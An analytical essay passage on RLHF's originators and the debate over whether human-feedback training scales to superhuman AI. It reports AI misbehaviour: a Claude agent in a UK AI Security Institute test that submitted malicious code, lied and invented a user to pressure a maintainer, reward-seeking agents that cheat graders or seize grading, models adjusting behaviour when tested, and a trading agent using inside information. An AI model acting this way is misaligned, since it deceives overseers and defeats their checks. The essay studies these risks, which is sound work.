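| 9 September | Loss of control within three years | 15% | All things considered |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None stated |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | "significantly more than a 10% risk" | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
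| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year | "maybe a 1/3 chance" | Development doesn't slow down |

Christiano described the September figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He put the risk at 4% in the first year and 15% over three years, which implies that he expected it to rise to an average of about 6% a year in the second and third years.

It's harder to tell how much his view changed between September and November. On a ratio scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so even his earlier figure of 4% would be "more like" 10% than 1%. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to new evidence, the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also attributes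 to him a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, but this is a paraphrase, not a quotation.

Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now. He argued that the companies' security is too weak to prevent theft. If a company discovered a serious danger and slowed down, someone who had stolen its methods could carry on, so slowing down would have a major downside. In the lectures, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said that developers should "slow down immediately until we actually have the infrastructure to slow down later". He meant that they should stop training bigger and smarter models, not give up AI. In the interview, he stressed that he spoke as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

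### Systems that pursue the reward

Christiano's early essays were largely about overseers who can't tell good work from bad. In 2026, he puts more emphasis on the system's goals. He wrote in September that developers train agents "to get as much reward as they can", and that this could lead an agent to undermine human control, seek power and hide what it has done. The agent's goal might be the reward itself or something that usually accompanied reward during training.

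This worry is closely connected to the older one. Suppose that an agent earns one point if a grader accepts its work and nothing otherwise. When the agent works honestly, the grader accepts the result with probability s. When it cheats, the grader catches it with probability c. Cheating earns more on average if

1 − c > s.

On a task where honest work succeeds 95% of the time, a grader who catches 6% of the cheating makes honesty the better strategy. If honest work succeeds only 20% of the time, the grader has to catch more than 80%. As agents take on harder tasks, honest work tends to succeed less often, and graders catch less of the cheating because those tasks are also harder for people to judge.

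An agent that only wants reward looks like one that wants to do the task well until the graders start to miss problems, as with Leike's example of a model that avoids only the bugs reviewers would find. Such an agent would use its ability against a poor overseer, whereas Christiano had hoped in his 2014 essay that a poor overseer would mostly waste a clever machine's ability.

Better graders raise c, so they should help for a while. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano expects them, along with fixes for reward hacking, to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't believe any one of today's methods is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under human control. A superintelligent agent might gain more by taking control of the grading than by fooling the grader, and catching more ordinary cheating wouldn't prevent this. Patel writes that the hope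 is for AI systems to find a solution during the intelligence explosion. This resembles Leike's plan but leaves much less time to check the AI systems' work.

In Toronto, Christiano gave an example of an agent that treated a person's judgment as an obstacle. According to Field, a Claude agent submitted malicious code to a software project on GitHub during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When the human maintainer blocked it, the agent lied and invented another user to argue that the code was reasonable. The agent needed the maintainer's approval and tried to get it through social pressure, although the maintainer wasn't grading it for training. The incident is also a reason to be cautious about Leike's encouraging results, because automated audits measure behaviour only in scenarios someone has thought to try.

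Christiano has another worry about the audits. He told his audience that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. Leike had considered this a minor factor in the 2025 results.

In an article about the lectures, Field writes that RLHF is a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", and credits this to "the researchers", meaning Christiano and the lectures' host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field doesn't specify which of them used the phrase, and the next quotation, about the difference between answers people like and the goals they intended, is Hinton's. The phrase would fit what Christiano has written elsewhere, but the article isn't enough evidence to treat it as his verdict on RLHF.

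### Irving: no data from beyond human level

Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. In June 2026, he told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies all have roughly the same plan, which is to give models a good character, have models help supervise themselves as they get stronger, and watch them closely for bad behaviour. Irving said this could work, but he didn't think anyone had a strong argument that it would.

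He expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level. The encouraging evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in many ways and that researchers trained in settings they understood. He imagined sending a perfectly aligned superintelligence back in time to supervise its own training, which would probably go fine, perhaps even with today's algorithms. But researchers have to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and nobody knows whether that works.

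Irving has distrusted generalisation for years, partly because of Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. Sparrow had learned to answer factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When the researchers also taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions carefully but was "very happy" to write horrible racist poems. He said that more capable models may well generalise better, but that people shouldn't rely on this as much as they do.

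Irving recalled having the same disagreement with Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. As Irving remembers it, Amodei thought that if researchers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then made it larger, the good behaviour would generalise. If Irving remembers correctly, Amodei was an originator who took the limit less seriously, because good behaviour that generalised would spare people from having to judge every superhuman output. But this account comes from Irving's memory of an old conversation in which he disagreed with Amodei.

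The interviewer, Tom Reed, also asked Irving about an argument by Rohin Shah, Irving's former DeepMind colleague. Shah argues that developers mostly train models on tasks that take a week, or a month at most, which is too short for taking over the world to be a useful strategy, so models shouldn't learn it. Irving called this "completely wrong". A plan that takes years can consist of steps that each take less than a week, and a model that has learned to plan, carry out such steps and correct its mistakes may already have the skills it needs.

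He acknowledges that debate, his own proposal, still fails in theory when an argument is long and muddled and neither debater can find the flaw. He told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution to this problem". Current models also can't test the idea properly, because their exchanges lose accuracy after a couple of turns, while people can argue for hours.

He still thinks setting capable systems against each other could work if people design the contest well. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as US Senate majority leader could choose when to call a vote. Johnson would wait until enough opponents had left the chamber, and then win. An equally skilled rival could have explained the trick to everyone, and the Senate could have changed the rule.

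Irving is also less pessimistic than some critics of the whole approach. At a conference in August 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected current human institutions to be unable to align superintelligence. Irving indicated strong disagreement, according to gustaf's transcript of the debate (*Transcript*, 2026).

But asked when AI companies should slow down, Irving answered "Now". He thinks superintelligence could arrive in two or three years, but accepts that it might take ten or twenty. Developers can try again if an experiment produces a weak model, but they may be unable to undo a bad enough alignment failure.

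### Then and now

The biggest practical disagreement is about what happens around human level. Leike expects the automated researcher to emerge from many small improvements, which would let researchers adapt their safeguards along the way. Irving thinks the evidence may stop being informative just when models overtake their supervisors. Christiano said in Toronto that AI might go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Even if Leike is right that each step will be small, the steps could come too quickly for researchers to adapt. He also wrote before the rapid progress of mid-2026, which may explain some of the disagreement.

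Christiano's views have changed most on timing. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) reprints his November 2016 essay of the same name, in which he considered the possibility of building human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He thought people "wouldn't know how to align" it. Mowshowitz finds that, apart from the timing, Christiano's current picture is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016.

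| Person and subject | Earlier statement | Statement in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, on aligning advanced AI | 2016: people "wouldn't know how to align" AI built from familiar ideas | Expects people to lose control of superintelligence without "more robust alignment" | Sharpened, but still conditional |
| Christiano, on timing | 2023: "very unclear" whether the problems become fatal before AI transforms society | Loss of control is possible "in the very near term" | Sharpened |
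| Leike, on current methods | 2023: RLHF and similar methods "will not scale to superintelligence" | Many current approaches "won't work the same way" once people can't understand what models do | Kept, in softer words |
| Leike, on the automated researcher | 2023: will probably be superhuman in some important ways | People will be able to read and understand its work | Softened |
| Irving, on debate | 2018: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", if the proposal's central claim holds | No good solution to arguments whose flaws neither side can find | Doubts sharpened |
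| Irving, on generalisation | 2018 or 2019, as he recalls: good behaviour may not carry over | Still distrusts it | Kept |

Christiano's new estimates are consistent with some of his earlier optimism. In 2019, his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. A 15% risk over three years still means that avoiding catastrophe is the more likely outcome for that period.

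Leike, Christiano and Irving went on to make careers of studying these limits, so they probably take them more seriously than the others who developed RLHF. The companies may end up with researchers who take them less seriously. Irving suggested an "evaporative cooling effect" in how much people believe that generalisation will go the right way. If so, the doubters would move elsewhere and the more trusting researchers would stay at the companies.

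## How commercial success has been read, and what the originators had claimed

By January 2023, two months after its launch, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, whose developers had warned that the method depends on people being able to judge the results. ChatGPT's success has led people to make much stronger claims about RLHF than its originators did.

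People who write that the originators promised to solve alignment with RLHF are misreporting them. The argument that alignment is easy because ChatGPT succeeded may be wrong, but making it doesn't misrepresent what anyone said. Some people also confuse two meanings of "aligned", using it first for a chatbot that follows instructions and later for an AI that would be safe however capable it became.

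### Few writers say the originators promised a solution

Clear cases of misreporting are rare. The closest is probably in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), an academic critique. Its introduction states that RLHF "presents itself as a straightforward method" for ensuring AI oversight and safety, and cites the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The citation comes directly after the word "oversight", so the sentence may mean only that the paper offered a way to oversee AI. But a reader could easily conclude that Christiano and colleagues had presented RLHF as a simple route to safety, when their paper was mainly about saving human time.

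The critics mostly target AI companies and researchers who, they say, often claim that RLHF makes language models conform to human values. They call RLHF, and a variant in which an AI gives the feedback, "woefully insufficient" for AI safety. Leike, one of RLHF's developers, said something similar about superhuman systems in 2023.

Technical papers make the smaller mistake of describing RLHF as a way to align models with human values. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) introduces it as a method that researchers proposed "to align LLMs with human values". *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) calls training on human preferences "an effective solution" to the problem of aligning models with such values, and cites the InstructGPT paper for that aim. In that paper, Ouyang and colleagues had claimed only to fit the model to the preferences of a particular group of people.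 Still, neither of the later papers says that RLHF will work on systems people can't judge, and the survey describes a common failure in which models become harmless but less helpful by avoiding questions.

Some critics have reported Christiano's view accurately. Casper and colleagues quote his description of RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to "productively work on more challenging alignment problems".

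### What "aligned" means when a company uses it

The confusion over the word "aligned" is much more common, and the originators contributed to it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which relates AI alignment to legal theory, quotes a post by Lowe and Leike in which OpenAI says it uses RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". Google wrote only that it used RLHF to "further improve" its chatbot Bard.

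Lowe and Leike's sentence is defensible because "more aligned" is a comparison, and InstructGPT did follow instructions better and make things up less often than GPT-3. But people can easily drop the "more" and call a model aligned, as though a model either is aligned or isn't.

Since at least 2018, Christiano has used "aligned" more strictly, to mean that an AI is trying to do what a person wants. Good behaviour is evidence of this but doesn't prove it, because a system that is only trying to get high ratings may behave well too. An AI that is aligned in this sense might still do great damage if it misunderstood what the person wanted.

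Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano was already worried about what people would take "alignment" to mean. He wrote, in a passage that Casper quoted in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, that companies might use alignment research to train extremely cautious chatbots. People annoyed by those chatbots might come to associate the whole problem with "making AI systems inoffensive", and he worried that this could turn people against the idea of AI alignment. The same association could also make people complacent, because a company that makes its chatbot inoffensive can appear to have solved alignment.

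### Belrose and Pope: AI is easy to control

The serious optimists have their own arguments and don't need to misstate what the originators claimed. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering", according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), a reply by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes.

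Belrose and Pope start by comparing AI with children. Parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, through examples, rewards and punishments, yet most people turn out reasonably kind and absorb the values of their culture. Developers have far more control over an AI. They can change every connection in its network, run the same test thousands of times, and erase its memory between tests so it can't adapt.

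They also argue that training tends to remove hidden plots. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train a network, adjusts the network in ways that improve its performance. If part of the network is used to plan a murder, training can repurpose that part for useful work.

Belrose and Pope also argued that human values must be fairly simple, because children learn them within a few years. They added that language models can already make sensible moral judgments about complicated actions. They concluded that an AI would probably learn right from wrong before it became dangerous, and would then want to help people keep it moral as it grew more powerful. Each generation of AI could help control the next, and they expected that "this process can continue indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability".

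If they are right, the originators' argument is much weaker. People would still be unable to judge some of a superhuman system's work, but this would matter less because the system would apply the values it had learned on easier tasks. Leike and Burns had been studying the same possibility at OpenAI, without assuming that it would work out.

The critics mostly accept that current models are controllable. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that access to a network's numbers is very different from understanding them. Pope replied that by calling AI a "white box" he had meant that developers can optimise it directly, not that they can read its thoughts. This answers Soares's objection but raises another, because developers have to optimise the network for something. If they use human ratings, gradient descent will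 remove a hidden plan only when the plan leads to lower ratings. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* similarly argues that if an AI has an unrelated goal and scores well because it understands that it has to, training would make it better at scoring well without necessarily changing the goal.

Byrnes objected that nearly everything in the essay depends on future AI being trained like the language models of 2023, which learned to predict text and then went through RLHF or something similar. On that assumption, he found many of the optimistic arguments plausible, and many of the pessimistic ones too. But he expected the most powerful AI to work differently, for instance by continuing to learn during use, so an experiment on Monday might be little help in understanding the system on Tuesday. Belrose answered that developers could still change such a system's network directly.

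The disagreement that matters most for RLHF is about the last step, from one generation of AI to the next. In the comments on Byrnes's post, the researcher Sam Marks wrote that he was also very optimistic about staying safe with language models not much smarter than the smartest people. He was most worried about systems much smarter than that, and couldn't tell whether Belrose and Pope were discussing them. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that seeing AI below human level oversee other AI below human level is only weak evidence about superhuman systems, because its author had already expected that to work.

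One commenter replied that researchers could take smaller steps. A narrow AI that only proved theorems could solve some of the mathematical problems in alignment without being dangerous itself. This looks more realistic now that AI can prove famous conjectures and a computer can check the proofs, but it only helps with the parts of alignment that someone can state as theorems.

### Turner: the arguments for hidden scheming are weak

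Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, gave RLHF more credit in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He called reinforcement learning methods humanity's best current tools for aligning AI and wrote, "No rlhf, then no gpt-4 (as we know it)."

He mainly argues against the counting argument, which some researchers use to predict that AI will secretly scheme against people. They reason that an honest AI has to have fairly specific goals, while a scheming AI could have almost any goal and still behave well during training to get what it wants later. Since possible schemers far outnumber honest systems, they conclude that training will probably produce a schemer.

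Turner answers with the example of a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and the answer can be any of 19,999 numbers. The network trained on only 992 problems. It could have given any answer to each of the others and still matched its training data perfectly, so almost every rule that fits the data gets other sums wrong. Someone who counted the rules would therefore expect the network not to learn to add, but it did.

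I think this answers a simple version of the counting argument well, though critics of the essay replied that they had never meant that version. It doesn't answer the originators' argument. They worried that training would reward the wrong thing wherever evaluators make consistent mistakes, and that worry doesn't depend on counting possible systems. In Turner's example, all 992 answers were correct. If the teacher had always forgotten to carry the one, a network that generalised well would have learned to make the same mistake on new problems.

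Turner also writes that he is "not putting forward a positive argument for alignment being easy," and he excludes AI that developers deliberately train to act on its own. He doubts only that a larger language model with "light" RLHF would turn into a schemer. In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one reader agreed that this was unlikely but thought the chance was closer to 5% than 0.1%. The reader also doubted that "light RLHF" still described models like GPT-4, which had probably had a good deal of training on tasks such as coding as well. Companies have greatly expanded that kind of training since then, so Turner's conclusion covers less of what they now build.

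Another reader replied by quoting Christiano from the 2017 paper, which describes the agent's goal as producing behaviour that the human prefers, and from his 2023 post, including his doubts about simple versions of the approach. The quotations don't refute Turner, but they show that someone can be impressed by RLHF's results without disagreeing with the person who led its development. Turner also suggested that debate presupposes an AI that wants its reward. A commenter defended debate as "an attempt at writing down a less hackable reward function", which would be useful whatever the AI wants.

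### Will alignment happen by default?

By late 2025, optimists had much more model behaviour to cite as evidence. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* (2025) that models kept getting better at doing what developers intended as companies applied more reinforcement learning. He called the models "really nice and somewhat naive". He wasn't fully convinced of his thesis and invited people to attack it.

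Garriga-Alonso thinks that many famous examples of AI misbehaviour show models trying to please. In one, a trading agent gets inside information about a coming merger and buys the shares after its manager says the company is counting on it. He compares the agent to a subordinate who takes a hint from the boss. He also cites a finding that models misbehave almost 100% of the time when instructions clearly encourage it, and almost never when instructions clearly discourage it.

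That is good evidence that the models follow instructions, but weaker evidence that they are safe, since a safe trader wouldn't break the law on a hint. An experiment by Cundy and Gleave is more relevant to the originators' question. They based part of the reward on a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity, and the model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. The evaluator didn't have to spot each lie, and people would need that kind of help with superhuman systems. But someone still had to build the detector and know that it worked.

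He takes the strongest objection to be that models aren't yet capable enough to take over, so they have no reason to try. He replies that they aren't capable of hiding such plans either. People can read the reasoning that models write before answering, and it has mostly been honest. He thinks models learn what is good and bad from human writing, and that later training only has to push them in the right direction. On this view, RLHF's success owes much to the text that models learn from, so it is weaker evidence of how far human ratings can go.

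Simon Lermen argued on the podcast *Will we get alignment by default?* that people might get only one chance at alignment and that current methods were too weak. Garriga-Alonso expects many chances. He says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", partly because AI has improved smoothly and no single new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage. The article also reports that David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, said that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but he expects "lots of stuff" to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Leike has expressed a similar reservation about current results.

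Garriga-Alonso limits even his boldest claim to current models. In his profile for a research training programme, he writes that "alignment is solved for models in the current paradigm", but that future models still carry a risk and researchers should try to forecast what they will look like.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sets no such limit. His *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026) criticises AI 2040, a proposal to slow AI development worldwide, and compares alignment with aviation safety. Nobody has a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash, so engineers find a cause, such as metal fatigue, fix it and go on to the next. Decker asks how telling an AI not to kill everyone is so different from telling it to write code, and concludes that "an aligned AI is simply a capable one".

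This is the clearest example of confusing the two meanings of "aligned". An AI has to be capable to follow a difficult instruction, so in that sense more capable models are better aligned. But the instruction not to kill anyone doesn't test the same thing. People can check whether a model's code runs and correct the model if it doesn't, but nobody could correct an AI after it had killed everyone.

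A reader of Decker's post summarized the reasoning as follows: current AI is aligned, future AI will behave like current AI but be smarter, so future AI will be aligned. The reader pointed out that many pessimists reason the same way from the premise that current AI is not aligned. Both sides assume that future AI will behave like current AI, which the originators questioned.

Scott Alexander attacked the same assumption with a story in *Nicholas Decker in Hell* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. After some months he stops doing either. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him, all stronger than they are, and see no danger because the beatings have worked so well. The reader can see that Decker has obeyed because he is weak, so the demons can infer little from his obedience about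 what he will do when he is strong.

The story assumes that AI resembles a person who wants to escape, and Decker could reply that it is more like an aeroplane. Alexander thinks AI is somewhere in between. In his example, a child punished for stealing biscuits might learn that stealing is wrong, come to fear biscuits, or just take more care not to get caught. Nobody knows in detail which of these RLHF resembles. Alexander accepts that good behaviour may turn out to be deeply ingrained, and mentions early research in which bad habits learned on some kinds of task did not immediately spread to others.

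### The complaint that RLHF was too successful

Other critics accept that RLHF worked but regret it, arguing that it made AI profitable sooner and hid problems that would otherwise have worried people. Christiano replied to these arguments in a January 2023 post explaining why he had worked on the method. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged him in the comments.

Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI development as "something on the order of $10B of investment", by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share $5 billion or more.

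Christiano said the estimate was unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT did well because it was a conversational assistant that was easy for anyone to use, and because most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He also thought that OpenAI could have achieved a very similar effect by training the model to imitate good conversations, and that people would have discovered what the models could do anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

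Comparing definitions resolved part of the dispute. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including internal spending at companies such as Google, and he estimated the total at $200–500 billion for the year. On that basis, $10 billion is a 2–5% increase, and Christiano said he would probably agree. They still disagreed about the effect on how soon very powerful AI would arrive.

| | Habryka | Christiano |
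|---|---|---|
| Main reason for ChatGPT's success | RLHF | Easy access, a conversational format and progress people hadn't noticed |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| Whether other training would have worked nearly as well | Probably not | Yes, imitation of good conversations |

A few weeks later, Habryka thought he had new evidence that a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. Microsoft had released a chatbot, Sydney, that was often hostile to its users, and some people guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just used poor data, since Sydney kept repeating itself and older models trained without RLHF did not. Neither of them knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the example is weak evidence.

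Christiano later added a note to his post saying that he still thought RLHF was great, but that people "overestimate (and misunderstand in all kinds of wild directions)" its practical effect compared with other training methods companies could have used. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

If Christiano is right that a different method would have produced nearly the same product, optimists can't use ChatGPT as strong evidence for RLHF. Even if Habryka is right that RLHF was very important commercially, that doesn't show it will work when people can't judge the results.

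Critics also complain that RLHF hides problems, because it teaches models to avoid only what looks bad. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on AI governance and the global south, argues that RLHF's measured success "gives cover" to companies that want to present advanced models as "safe enough" and resist limits on development. It also acknowledges widespread doubt that RLHF will do much to align the most capable AI.

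Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see the raw problems, or deliberately give a model a weak evaluator and check its work with a better one. He also doubted that companies without RLHF would have looked for deeper solutions, and thought they would probably have found cruder ways to make the same problems less visible. This is a reasonable answer about research, but it does less to address the worry about cover, because a company can point to a polite chatbot when arguing with regulators whether or not its researchers know better.

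He also disagreed with the most confident pessimists. He considered it an open question whether models would learn to deceive people despite simple precautions, and thought the existing arguments could make this plausible but couldn't raise anyone's confidence "to 90% rather than 50%".

In the same post he asked safety researchers to "reject a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'". He wrote that work on RLHF could be valuable, but that people should justify it by explaining which important failure it helps to fix. One of his examples was training AI to give more correct answers where people can't easily judge them.

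### How much the success should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's beliefs. To compare two hypotheses, multiply the odds between them before the evidence by

P(evidence | first hypothesis) / P(evidence | second hypothesis).

Suppose, with probabilities invented for illustration, that the chance of getting good assistants along the way is 0.9 if RLHF scales to superhuman systems and 0.85 if it fails once its outputs are beyond human judgment. The second figure is high because people can judge most of what today's assistants do. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.06. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should therefore raise their probability that RLHF scales from 50% to 51.4% after seeing good assistants.

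An optimist could fairly object that 0.85 is too generous to pessimists who predicted that AI would behave badly from the start, because they can always explain away good results afterwards. If the chance were only 0.45, the ratio would be 2 and the belief would rise from 50% to 67%. The objection is weaker against the originators, who wrote down their condition before ChatGPT existed. Stiennon and colleagues expected their techniques to apply to any task that people could feasibly evaluate, so anyone who accepted their view would have expected good assistants.

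The result looks different with a third hypothesis, that human feedback would be too expensive or would fail early.

| Hypothesis | Belief before ChatGPT | Chance of good assistants | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF scales to superhuman work | 30% | 0.9 | 42% |
| RLHF works until people can't judge the results, then fails | 40% | 0.85 | 53% |
| RLHF is too expensive or fails early | 30% | 0.1 | 5% |

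Belief that RLHF scales has risen by 12 percentage points, and belief in the originators' hypothesis by 13. Both gains came almost entirely from the third row, and the odds between the first two have hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the first row could still truthfully say that ChatGPT had made them more optimistic.

The success does count against some early doubts, such as those of machine learning researchers who thought before 2017 that training on human evaluations was impractical, and Leike's own about the 2017 project. Turner's essay adds the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that reinforcement learning "looks unpromising" because a system might seize control of its own reward. Bostrom expected this to happen as systems became more intelligent, so the success counts only partly against him, but he didn't foresee how useful the method would be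 before then. Transformer recounts that prominent researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could be made to understand human values at all. Language models turned out to understand them fairly well, though critics of Belrose and Pope reply that understanding what people want isn't the same as caring about it.

To separate the first two hypotheses, researchers need tasks whose answers the evaluators can't judge but someone can check later. Suppose a model trained on those evaluators' ratings has an 80% chance of giving reliably correct answers if RLHF scales and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Someone who thought RLHF had a 50% chance of scaling would then raise that to 80% after one clear success, or lower it to 20% after one clear failure. The satisfaction of even a billion users can't substitute for this test, because users mostly judge answers to questions that people can judge.

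### The originators' part in the confusion

The originators caused some of the confusion themselves. Leike and colleagues called their 2018 paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which sounds like a claim that reward modelling makes alignment scale, but they presented this as an open question. OpenAI described InstructGPT as "more aligned" in a post for a general audience, but put its caveat about superhuman systems in the discussion section of the paper. Leike's essay on why he was optimistic came out just after ChatGPT, and most people probably wouldn't read far enough to see that RLHF was only the first part of the plan he was defending.

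Their employers also had reasons to prefer the looser language. "Aligned" is an attractive word for a product and sounds more scientific than "polite" or "obedient". Researchers who needed computing power and colleagues had some reason to stress, truthfully, that their methods worked. None of this shows that they meant to mislead anyone, and the optimistic passages often appear in the same documents as the warnings.

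People who followed the field closely had little excuse for missing those warnings. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the plan to use weaker AI to align stronger AI "might well not work", and that most of the people working on it would probably agree. But a customer who read only OpenAI's product announcements would have learned that RLHF made models more aligned, and might never have seen Christiano's request to keep progress on RLHF separate from progress on alignment.
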